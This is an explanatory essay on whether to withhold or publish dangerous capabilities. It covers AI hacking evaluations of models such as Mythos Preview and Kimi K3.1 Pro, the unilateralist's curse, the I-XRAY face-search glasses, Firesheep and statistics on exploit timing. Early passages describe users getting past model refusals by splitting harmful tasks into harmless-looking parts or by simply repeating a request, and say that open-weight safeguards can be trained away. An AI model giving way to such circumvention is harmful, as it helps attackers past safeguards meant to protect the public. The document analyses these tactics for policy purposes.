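When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images in 2023, it trained the model not to identify people from their faces. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused such requests more than 98 per cent of the time in internal tests. The refusals also made the model less useful to blind people who tried it through an app called Be My Eyes. They wanted to know what the people around them looked like, and OpenAI had to work out how much the model could safely describe.

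A refusal by one product doesn't stop someone from causing the same harm with another. I-XRAY matched faces with PimEyes and used its language model only to read web pages, so a refusal by the model to identify faces would not have stopped it. Users can also get around many refusals, including those meant to stop hackers, by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

Refusals are weaker still in open-weight models, because users can train them away, and sometimes repeating the request is enough. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model declined a few of the hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked again a small number of times.

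### Removing training material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model has to limit the model's capabilities before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, in which the model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

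Moonshot then compared the result with a version it had trained without the cuts. Each model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program with the usual defences switched on. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

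The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest presumably came from better general programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. An attacker could also recover some of the missing ability by training the model on security material, much of which is public, or by giving the model more than three attempts.

Moonshot's defence is that K3.1 Pro adds little to what people can already do. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported, and that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is flawed because closed models such as Fable 5 are sold with classifiers that block hacking, while users can remove any safeguards in Kimi's files. Other open models are a better comparison.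 In Moonshot's own tests, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, which was higher than the released Kimi but lower than Kimi would have scored without the cuts. On that measure the cuts did what Moonshot wanted, even though they left a very capable hacking tool.

The files became public on November 4, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### How long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed scarce

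Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, and AISI found the two models roughly equal at hacking. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5.

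OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in two weeks, so it must already have been working towards the same abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's explanation that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a company that withholds a model because of its hacking ability can expect its closest rivals to have something similar soon.

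GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not give everyone those abilities. Open-weight models matter more to an attacker who would otherwise be blocked. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where AISI had fewer tests, it was nearly seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

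If Mythos Preview had followed the same pattern, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. The evidence since then is mixed. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But on average it reached only step 17, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It also never got as far as running its own code in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in about 20 of them, according to CAISI (2026).

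Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 had begun to solve long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but that the strongest closed models were much more reliable.

K3 may have been weak at exploits because Fable 5's classifiers were working. A US official accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain the result. Fable 5 routes hacking questions to a weaker model, so anyone copying it would have collected few good exploits. The accusation is unproven, and any benefit from the classifiers was brief. By October, K3.1 Pro was solving 81 per cent of Moonshot's exploit tasks. AISI used different tasks, so this result doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview, but the gap in building exploits had clearly narrowed a great deal.

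Some researchers argued that much of the ability had never been scarce. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to eight small open-weight models. All eight found the most prominent flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort concluded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage lies in the system that security experts build around a model, not in the model itself.

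Results varied much more for a second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD. According to The Decoder, one open model reconstructed the whole published attack and produced roughly the real fix, while another classified the faulty code as safe. In tests by another company, Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 never did.

Those tests were easier than the original task because the models received the right piece of code and did not have to find an unknown flaw among millions of lines. To address this objection, AISLE then scanned whole codebases without telling the models where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that these scans, using models of similar size, also found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. An independent researcher repeated the scan on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at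 first to miss the flaw, but a second run put that in doubt (clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*).

AISLE has a commercial interest because it sells tools, but its results are good evidence that cheap models could already find some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. They are weaker evidence about whether those models could turn flaws into attacks, the ability that set Mythos Preview apart.

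### What a delay buys

Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find flaws and repair 90 per cent of them in nine months, fixing the same proportion of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months, the share still unrepaired is 0.1^(t/9). If attackers get an equally good model after six months, 0.1^(6/9), or about 22 per cent, of the flaws are still there for them to find.

| Defenders' lead | Flaws still unrepaired |
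|---|---|
| Two weeks | 88% |
| Two months | 60% |
| Four months | 36% |
| Six months | 22% |
| Seven months | 17% |
| Nine months | 10% |

The gap AISI measured would leave 36 per cent of the flaws if it lasted four months and 17 per cent if it lasted seven. The first month removes 23 per cent of the original flaws and the seventh only about 5 per cent, so the case for withholding a model weakens steadily, while the loss to people who could use it stays the same.

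These numbers are optimistic. By late May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software, or 14 per cent. Anthropic did not say how long maintainers had had the reports, but if it was a month on average, and they kept repairing 14 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 40 per cent would remain after six months. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, partly because most maintainers were still inside the usual 90-day period before a flaw is made public, so the true pace may be faster. But the easiest repairs tend to come first, and a repair protects nobody until people install it, which never happens on some equipment.

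The remainder matters more than the percentage suggests, because an attacker needs only one flaw in the right place. Anthropic projected from the flaws its specialists had checked that its scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. Twenty-two per cent of those is about 840.

### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation assumes that every developer able to release the capability without safeguards holds back for the six months. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why collective restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows.

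Suppose several well-meaning developers each have a similar model whose release would do more harm than good. Each estimates the value of releasing it, some too low and others too high. Most correctly decide to withhold it, but the developer with the highest estimate releases it, and one release is enough to cause the harm. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer rather than the average one, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

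If each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that at least one releases is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With two developers, roughly the situation in April when only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had reached that level, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. With twenty it would be 64 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that the developers decide independently, but they read the same test results, hire from the same small group of people and answer to some of the same governments. Suppose the general mood is relaxed half the time, when each developer has a 9 per cent chance of releasing, and cautious the other half, when each has a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 35 per cent. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be 5 per cent.

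Competition, by contrast, makes further releases more likely, because once one developer has released, the others can argue that their own versions add little harm. Moonshot reasoned this way about Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 5 per cent chance is also unlikely to be the same for every developer. If nine developers have a 1 per cent chance and the tenth has a 41 per cent chance, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a release rises to 46 per cent. Identifying the least cautious capable developer is therefore probably more useful than counting developers.

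Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement, by talking to them before acting or deferring to the group. Leahy did this and held back his copy of GPT-2. The Brown students published theirs, and that one copy was enough to make such a model available to anyone. But a group can also be wrong, and ten companies that agree to withhold a useful model may simply be protecting themselves.

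### Publicity, power and scrutiny

Since GPT-2, critics have accused developers of withholding models for publicity. They question the company's motives and also claim that the model is less dangerous than the company says. Outsiders can test the claim about the model, and for Mythos Preview they mostly found the danger real. AISI measured its abilities independently, and Mozilla shipped the repairs to Firefox. However, AISLE's tests show that Anthropic's most famous examples made the model look more unusual than it was.

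The commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Anthropic still earned money from Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, charging 2.5 times what it later charged for Fable 5, and the news coverage was advertising for both models. But a decision can be right even if the company profits from it. A better objection to publicity is that it can itself cause harm. OpenAI traced early discussion of misusing GPT-2 to media coverage, a small example of an announcement attracting the people it was meant to guard against. A company can reduce this harm by describing a danger in general terms, but that makes the danger harder for others to check.

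Restricted release also gives power to whoever chooses the approved users. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners, later in consultation with the US government, and a hospital or small software company had no obvious way to join. Clearview AI offered its face search to police and investors while keeping it from the people whose faces were in its database, so limiting access doesn't by itself make a capability safer for the public. Fable 5's block on distillation protects against copies without safeguards, and also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

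Anthropic replies that the partners' repairs reach everybody who uses their software. That is true for Firefox users, who benefited without access to Mythos Preview. But the repairs don't help a company that runs in-house software, which no partner will ever scan. Such a company needs a good public model with safeguards it can get past by proving who it is, so OpenAI's programme suits it better than Glasswing did. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, argues that defenders were never really shut out, because cheaper models in a good system can do much of the work. That may be right for a company that can afford AISLE or has its own experts.

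Withholding makes outside scrutiny harder, but an open release doesn't always allow full scrutiny either. Nobody could check most of Glasswing's ten thousand flaws in May, because publishing them before they were repaired would have helped attackers, and Anthropic promised details only once the repairs were widely installed. Anybody can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure how well it hacks, but they can't check Moonshot's central claim, that removing the training material lowered the score from 90.5 to 81 per cent, because Moonshot kept the stronger version to itself. Publishing that version would have let others check the claim, but it would also have released the ability that Moonshot had tried to remove. A government institute could test both versions in private and publish the difference.

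## How a published demonstration can protect people

A published demonstration protects people only if somebody acts on it. Those who might act are the people at risk, companies whose products make the abuse possible, lawmakers and courts, and researchers who build defences.

People at risk need an effective precaution that they can take without expert help and that news reports describe correctly. If someone demonstrated the software that copies keys from photographs, anyone could protect themselves by keeping their keys in a pocket.

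A company can repair or drop a product only if it controls the weak point. It also needs a reason to act, such as customers who might leave or a law it might be breaking. A lock maker could redesign its keys, but the maker of the phone camera could do little about the problem and might not consider it its responsibility.

Lawmakers and courts can use a demonstration to answer the claim that a danger is hypothetical. This works only if the demonstration accurately shows what the system can do and someone brings it up when lawmakers or judges are making a decision, which may be years after the news coverage.

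Researchers need enough detail to reproduce the abuse and test a defence against it. A defence also has to be possible, and a purely technical defence against face search is hard to imagine because people can't change their faces.

### What followed I-XRAY

Nguyen posted the I-XRAY video on September 30, 2024. He wrote that he and Ardayfio would not release any product or code and that the aim was to "raise awareness of what's possible today with consumer tech," as quoted in PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person’s Private Details*. The project drew attention, first in 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* and then in a long New York Times article. The students discussed it with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, at an event described by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. In January 2025, the Boston radio station WBUR devoted an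 episode, *Dox Glasses*, to Hoda's experience.

The students published a guide to help people at risk remove themselves from the services the students had used. It links to the removal pages of two face search engines, PimEyes and FaceCheck, and two people-search sites, FastPeopleSearch and Instant Checkmate, according to Laptop Mag's *Are my Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses spying on me?*. There is a little evidence that removal works, but it comes from one person and one search engine. I-XRAY failed to identify Joseph Cox, a 404 Media reporter, because he had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*.

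Student News Daily's *Students use Meta's Ray Ban smart glasses to get personal info* quotes Nguyen as saying that people could "instantly delete" themselves and make the tool ineffective. That was too optimistic, because every site has its own removal procedure and there are many more data brokers than the guide's main links cover. If removal from the four sites took an hour and ten million people did it, they would spend about 5,000 working years in total, and everybody else would be as easy to find as before.

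Guides like this are often criticised for shifting the burden of protection to the people who might be harmed. That criticism is right for the general public. The organisations that wrote to Meta in April 2026 rejected opt-outs altogether as an answer to face recognition in glasses (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026). But a woman hiding from a violent former partner may not have known that PimEyes existed, and an hour spent on removal could be very worthwhile for her. The guide was probably most useful to people like her, though it is unknown how many of them read it.

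PimEyes director Giorgi Gobronidze said in Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* that the company had banned the students, was investigating six more accounts and would tighten its security, but he did not describe the new measures. PimEyes was still selling searches to the public in 2026, so a subscriber could presumably still look up strangers. No people-search site is known to have changed what it publishes.

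The publicity also did not deter Meta, whose memo about launching face recognition came about eight months after the video. The timing does not mean that I-XRAY encouraged the plan, because Meta had been considering the idea for years.

One reason so little changed is that no single company controlled the weak point. Meta replied that PimEyes would work with any camera. Gobronidze replied that the students could have used more accurate face recognition tools instead of PimEyes. Each part could in fact be replaced, so none of the makers had to treat I-XRAY as a flaw in its own product.

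### I-XRAY as evidence for lawmakers

The April letter from 75 organisations is the clearest case of anyone using I-XRAY as evidence. The signatories cited it to show that people had already used Meta's glasses to invade strangers' privacy. They wrote that the students had identified strangers "in real time," as the video suggests, but the students admitted that searches were slow and usually failed. Meta could use that exaggeration to dismiss the rest of the letter.

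Most of the official pressure on Meta came from something other than I-XRAY. On February 13, 2026, the day The New York Times reported Meta's plan for facial recognition glasses, EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In its letter, EPIC warned that wearers could identify patients, worshippers and protesters, and did not mention I-XRAY. In *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026), EPIC attributed the senators' March letter to the Times report and its own campaign.

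No known law cites I-XRAY. Most 2026 state bills on smart glasses, including one Utah enacted, would ban them in schools, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators’ eyes*. Bills in Louisiana and California deal with privacy more broadly. Another proposal concerned the light that shows when glasses are recording, but scholars interviewed by Northeastern Global News thought face recognition software was a better target.

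I-XRAY supports the scholars' view, since its creators thought the glasses were not essential and the glasses' recording light did not alert Hoda. Lawmakers who took the demonstration seriously would start with face search engines and the sites that sell home addresses. The glasses were the striking part of the video and may have drawn attention away from these services.

### Halo

In 2025 Nguyen and Ardayfio, who had left Harvard, announced a company, Halo, and its glasses, Halo X. The glasses listen to every conversation, transcribe it and show the wearer answers from AI models on a display that nobody else can see. Customers could preorder them for $249. The company had raised $1 million from investors, according to Biometric Update's *Harvard duo behind facial recognition glasses launching always-on speech recording*.

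Critics pointed out that the glasses had no light or other signal to warn people they were being recorded. Twelve US states make it illegal to record a conversation without everyone's permission. Ardayfio said users were responsible for getting consent, according to eWeek's *These AI Smart Glasses Are Always Recording*. Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor, compared such instructions to a car maker telling drivers to obey traffic rules. Halo promised to encrypt conversations and not to store recordings, which would protect the wearer's data from thieves but would not give the other person any choice about being recorded.

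Halo X does not identify faces and has no camera, although the company was considering one, so Halo was not selling I-XRAY. But two people who became famous for warning that glasses could let strangers learn too much about us were now selling glasses that secretly listen to strangers. This makes it easier to doubt their motives in 2024, but it doesn't make the demonstration less accurate, because the parts they combined were already on sale.

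### Firesheep

In 2010 many large websites encrypted the login page but sent everything else unencrypted. To recognise a user on later pages, a site gave the browser a *cookie*, a short code that the browser sent back with every request. On open Wi-Fi, such as a café's, anyone nearby could copy the code and use the site as that person without learning the password.

In October 2010, Eric Butler, an independent researcher, and Ian Gallagher, a security consultant, published a demonstration called Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. It monitored Wi-Fi traffic, listed the accounts it found and let the user enter one with a click or two. In his blog post *Firesheep, a day later*, Butler counted 129,000 downloads in little more than a day. The total had reached 919,997 by December 9, according to Butler and Gallagher's talk about the response, *Firesheep* (2010).

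Unlike with the weak point I-XRAY exposed, it was clear who was responsible for fixing this one. Each website could protect its own users by encrypting every page with HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol browsers use to load pages. Several large sites did so over the next three years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Google makes HTTPS compulsory for Gmail |
| September 2010 | Microsoft announces full encryption for Hotmail |
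| **October 2010** | **Butler and Gallagher release Firesheep** |
| November 2010 | Microsoft adds the option to Hotmail |
| January 2011 | Facebook begins to offer HTTPS as an option |
| March 2011 | Twitter adds an option to use HTTPS always |
| February 2012 | Twitter turns HTTPS on by default |
| November 2012 | Facebook starts switching its users to HTTPS |
| July 2013 | Facebook announces that HTTPS is on by default |

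Not everything below Firesheep in the table can be credited to it, because Microsoft had announced its plan a month before Firesheep's release (Threatpost's *FireSheep Fallout*). After the release, Facebook told a reporter that it was already testing encryption across the site and hoped to offer it "in the coming months" (Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*). It offered it about three months later.

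Facebook had other reasons to hurry. It had reportedly used the same feature in response to a crackdown in Tunisia, where the authorities were believed to be deleting dissidents' accounts (Prince, 2011, *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*). The day before the launch, somebody had posted a fake message on Zuckerberg's page, according to *Facebook now SSL-encrypted throughout*.

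Firesheep probably brought the encryption options forward by some months. It had made the danger obvious to ordinary users and reporters, who were asking Facebook why it had not acted. When Twitter (2011) announced its option, it stressed the risk of unsecured Wi-Fi, where Firesheep worked. But Firesheep alone can't explain the switch to encryption by default, since Google had made that change before the tool existed.

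Facebook's switch to HTTPS shows how little can be expected of individuals. When HTTPS was optional, users had only to find a setting and tick a box, which is far less work than following the I-XRAY guide. About 35 per cent were using HTTPS before Facebook started making it the default for everyone, according to the company's *Secure browsing by default* (2013). By July 2013, the company's change had encrypted virtually all traffic to the main site.

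Facebook's switch to encryption was slow partly for technical reasons. Makers of apps that ran inside Facebook needed time to upgrade, and encryption could add more than half a second to a first connection from Jakarta. Butler had written that "true success will be when Firesheep no longer works at all," a goal that took about 33 months to reach on Facebook's main site.

Users who wanted to act sooner often got bad advice. News headlines blamed open Wi-Fi, and some people recommended adding a password to the network. Butler and Gallagher replied that a password only made an attacker take one more step and that the websites were at fault. Antivirus programs began to target Firesheep, which did nothing about older tools that used the same flaw. A better response was HTTPS Everywhere, a browser add-on from EFF that requested encrypted connections but could help only on sites that offered them.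 More than 50,000 people installed it within days, according to Esguerra, a co-author of EFF's post on Firesheep.

### Companies named in an audit

The effect of publicity is hard to judge without knowing what companies would have done anyway. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) therefore compared companies that a public audit had named with companies it had not.

The earlier audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same pictures through the three companies' new versions and through similar products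 from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier, so steady progress across the industry is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these pictures in 2017 and they might have been improving from a worse start. The named companies might also have tuned their software to pictures like those in the test, and so improved less on other photographs. Even so,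 this is better evidence that publicity changes products than any available for Firesheep or I-XRAY.

This evidence, however, concerns flaws rather than misuse. Microsoft's customers wanted software that worked on darker-skinned women, so fixing the flaw made the product more valuable. People fear face search, by contrast, because it works. If an audit embarrassed PimEyes for failing on darker-skinned faces, the company would probably make its search more accurate, which would also make it more useful to stalkers. To stop misuse, a company usually has to sell less of a product or make it less convenient, and getting it to do so takes much stronger publicity or a law.

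### Fading warnings and written ones

Another objection to demonstrations is that people soon forget them. Several earlier tools did the same thing as Firesheep. Errata Security released a pair called Ferret and Hamster in 2007, and others followed in 2008 and 2009. According to Butler, they got some media attention, then people forgot or didn't care, and very little changed.

Warnings fade, but they can lead to lasting changes. By 2013, almost everyone was protected from Firesheep on Facebook, whether or not they remembered it. A demonstration can also become useful again long after the coverage ends, as I-XRAY did when the 75 organisations cited it 18 months later. Individual precautions are less durable, because someone who has opted out of four databases is still exposed if a fifth company collects the same photographs.

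Firesheep's history is evidence against the remaining objection, that a written description would warn people just as well without showing anyone how to build the system. Researchers had published on the hijacking of logins since at least 2004, and Butler found many articles that had been "essentially ignored." Earlier tools that worked had also changed little, so a working system was not enough either. Firesheep added ease of use. People who had never thought about cookies could watch a stranger's account open on a laptop, but the same simplicity made the tool attractive to abusers.

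The campaign against Name Tag suggests that a demonstration is not always necessary. The Times report in February 2026 contained none, yet EPIC responded the same day and senators within five weeks. In June, Meta removed its code the day after WIRED's report. Written reports were enough in these cases because they concerned a named company that was about to make a decision, and hardly anybody doubted that the feature would work, perhaps partly because of I-XRAY.

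A demonstration adds most when people disagree about whether an abuse is possible, or how easy it is. Nguyen and Ardayfio showed that two students could build a system for identifying strangers in a few days with some cheap subscriptions. Carnegie Mellon researchers had described a similar system years earlier, but readers could assume that building one required a university laboratory. The students published a video and a list of parts but no code, which had much of the persuasive effect of a working tool without giving one to the public.

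## How a published demonstration can help abusers

A video and a list of parts can help someone who wants to do harm, even without published code. How much they help depends on what that person already knew and what the publisher added.

### Ideas, attention and methods

Bostrom distinguishes several ways true information can help an abuser. One is an *idea hazard*, where learning the general idea is enough to help, even without the details. For example, if no burglar had ever thought of copying a key from a photograph, a newspaper report of the trick would give them all the idea, and a skilled burglar could work out the details alone. This hazard does not arise with someone who already had the idea.

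If a locksmiths' journal had described a trick for opening locks ten years ago and no burglar had read it, a front-page story about the trick would be only an attention hazard, because the information was already public. The story would still do most of the damage of a new discovery. Careful defensive work creates the same problem, because the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more attackers can learn from their published conclusions about where to look.

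A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in the example, the key-copying software itself. Its danger depends on which tools people could already get and how hard those were to use. The first key-copying app that works with a single tap could add a lot of danger even if ten clumsy ones exist, while one more app like the existing ones would add little. Firesheep similarly made an old attack available to people who could not have carried it out before.

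By this standard, I-XRAY gave researchers no new idea, since the Carnegie Mellon team had published it more than a decade earlier, but it probably did give the idea to many other people. The students withheld their code, but a stalker who learns about PimEyes from a news story can upload a photograph by hand and read the results without it. For the least skilled abusers, the useful information was the name of the service.

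Vividness makes a demonstration more persuasive but also more dangerous. Bostrom describes an *evocation hazard*, in which a vivid account sets off psychological processes that dry prose would not. A video of a stranger on a train being greeted by name may alarm a senator, but it may also inspire a jealous former partner to use the same technique.

Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may conclude that the secret is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, the book became a bestseller. Bostrom also thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, since the benefits of open information may be much greater than the harm.

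### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse increases misuse and when it reduces it. In international relations, the *offence-defence balance* means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the term to a piece of knowledge, which favours offence if it helps attackers more than defenders.

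Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have worked out its contents themselves or heard about them from other attackers, or if they lack the understanding, skills or money to use it. Publication most helps the people in between, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, and who falls in it depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps experts who had narrowly missed it, while code helps people with less skill, because an expert who had read the paper could write the code anyway. The files of a trained model help people who can't afford to train one.

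Attackers can also use knowledge that was meant for defence. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a recent case in which somebody released a tool to help detect a flaw in cPanel, which people use to manage websites. Attackers made a small change to the code and used it in widespread attacks. Similarly, the I-XRAY students' removal guide listed the sites from which people should delete themselves, and a stalker could use it as a list of places to look.

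Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if there is an affordable solution that people will adopt. Software flaws tend to meet all these conditions. A programmer can often fix a flaw completely in a few weeks, and an automatic update delivers the fix to millions of computers. Attackers are also quite likely to find a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects less.

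Locks are much harder to fix than software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, followed his field's custom of publishing flaws and described how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Every affected building would have needed new locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

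Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would usually be more like the locks, because AI tends to exploit how people live rather than a fault in a program. Their example was a gang that used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The gang succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up.

A face is even harder to protect. If somebody steals Ana's password, she can make it useless by choosing another, but deleting her faceprint from one search engine doesn't protect her in the same way. If she covered her face in public, her friends wouldn't recognise her either. The repairable weak points are the galleries and the sites that sell addresses, and Ana controls none of them. So a demonstration of face search can warn her of a danger that only companies and governments can remove, while an abuser can use what it shows the same evening.

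Defenders can sometimes use AI to detect AI misuse, but an attacker can use the detector too. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to spot it. When they kept only the Grover articles that got past a detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Publishing a detector may therefore help an attacker choose what to send.

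Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were comparing different kinds of weakness and acknowledged that AI cases would vary. Models that find software flaws do not fit this comparison well, because the model is AI but the weakness is in ordinary software. The lesson Shevlane and Dafoe drew from computer security also depends on quick repairs, and in 2026 repairs are often slow.

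### How quickly attackers use published exploits

Computer security offers the best measurements of what abusers do with a demonstration, because security companies can watch attacks as they happen. The most quoted figure comes from the *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which the security company CrowdStrike released on August 3, 2026. Between January and June 2026, CrowdStrike observed attackers exploiting flaws that had public exploit code, and 88 per cent of this exploitation took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

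The percentage is a share of the flaws that attackers exploited, not of all published exploits. Suppose researchers publish exploits for 1,000 flaws and attackers use 50 of them, 44 within two days. The figure would be 88 per cent, although attackers had quickly used only 4.4 per cent of the published exploits. Press coverage easily loses this distinction. In November CrowdStrike reported a newer figure of 91 per cent and a fastest case of 35 minutes. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, described the 91 per cent as a share of the exploited flaws that the company had observed. In Lagonsin's version, attackers had exploited 91 per cent of all flaws with public code within two days, which would be far more frightening.

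The sample is also unusual, because CrowdStrike's seven trillion events a day come from its own customers, which are organisations that pay for protection. CrowdStrike gives the percentage without the number of cases. Attackers keep using old flaws for years, so the figure probably covers only the first attack on each flaw. If so, the six-month window makes attackers look faster than they are, because when an exploit came out in June, the window closed before a late first attack could be counted.

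Broader counts are less alarming. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have used in the same six months, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in that time. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, the same as in 2024 and 2025, although many more flaws are now published. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), public exploits and real attacks are only loosely linked, because attackers ignore many published exploits and often use unpublished code.

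| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Observed exploitation of flaws with public exploit code, January to June 2026 | 88% within 48 hours of the code's release |
| Garrity | Newly exploited flaws compared with all flaws published, January to June 2026 | 1.4% |
| Garrity | Newly exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 23% |
| Householder and colleagues | Flaws with public exploit code, out of 75,807 | 4.2% |

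The term "public exploit" can be misleading. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, wrote that his team had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The team's most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit. AI systems now produce plausible fake exploits for well-known flaws, which waste both attackers' and defenders' time.

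These figures don't measure how many attacks publication causes. In almost a quarter of Garrity's cases, attackers used the flaw before it was published, so publication can't have given them the idea. It can still attract other attackers. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Disclosing a flaw can attract attackers even if no exploit is published, and so can releasing a repair, because attackers can study what the repair changed.

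The same published exploit can serve both legitimate testers and attackers. On April 29, 2026, a researcher published an exploit for CopyFail, a flaw that let someone with limited access to a Linux computer take full control of it. Several major versions of Linux had no fix yet. CrowdStrike found that about 94 per cent of the activity it saw in the first 24 hours was legitimate testing. But just over 20 hours after publication, it also found a group linked to Belarus using a slightly altered copy of the exploit against a Ukrainian government body. The testers far outnumbered the attacker, so a count of users would badly understate the harm.

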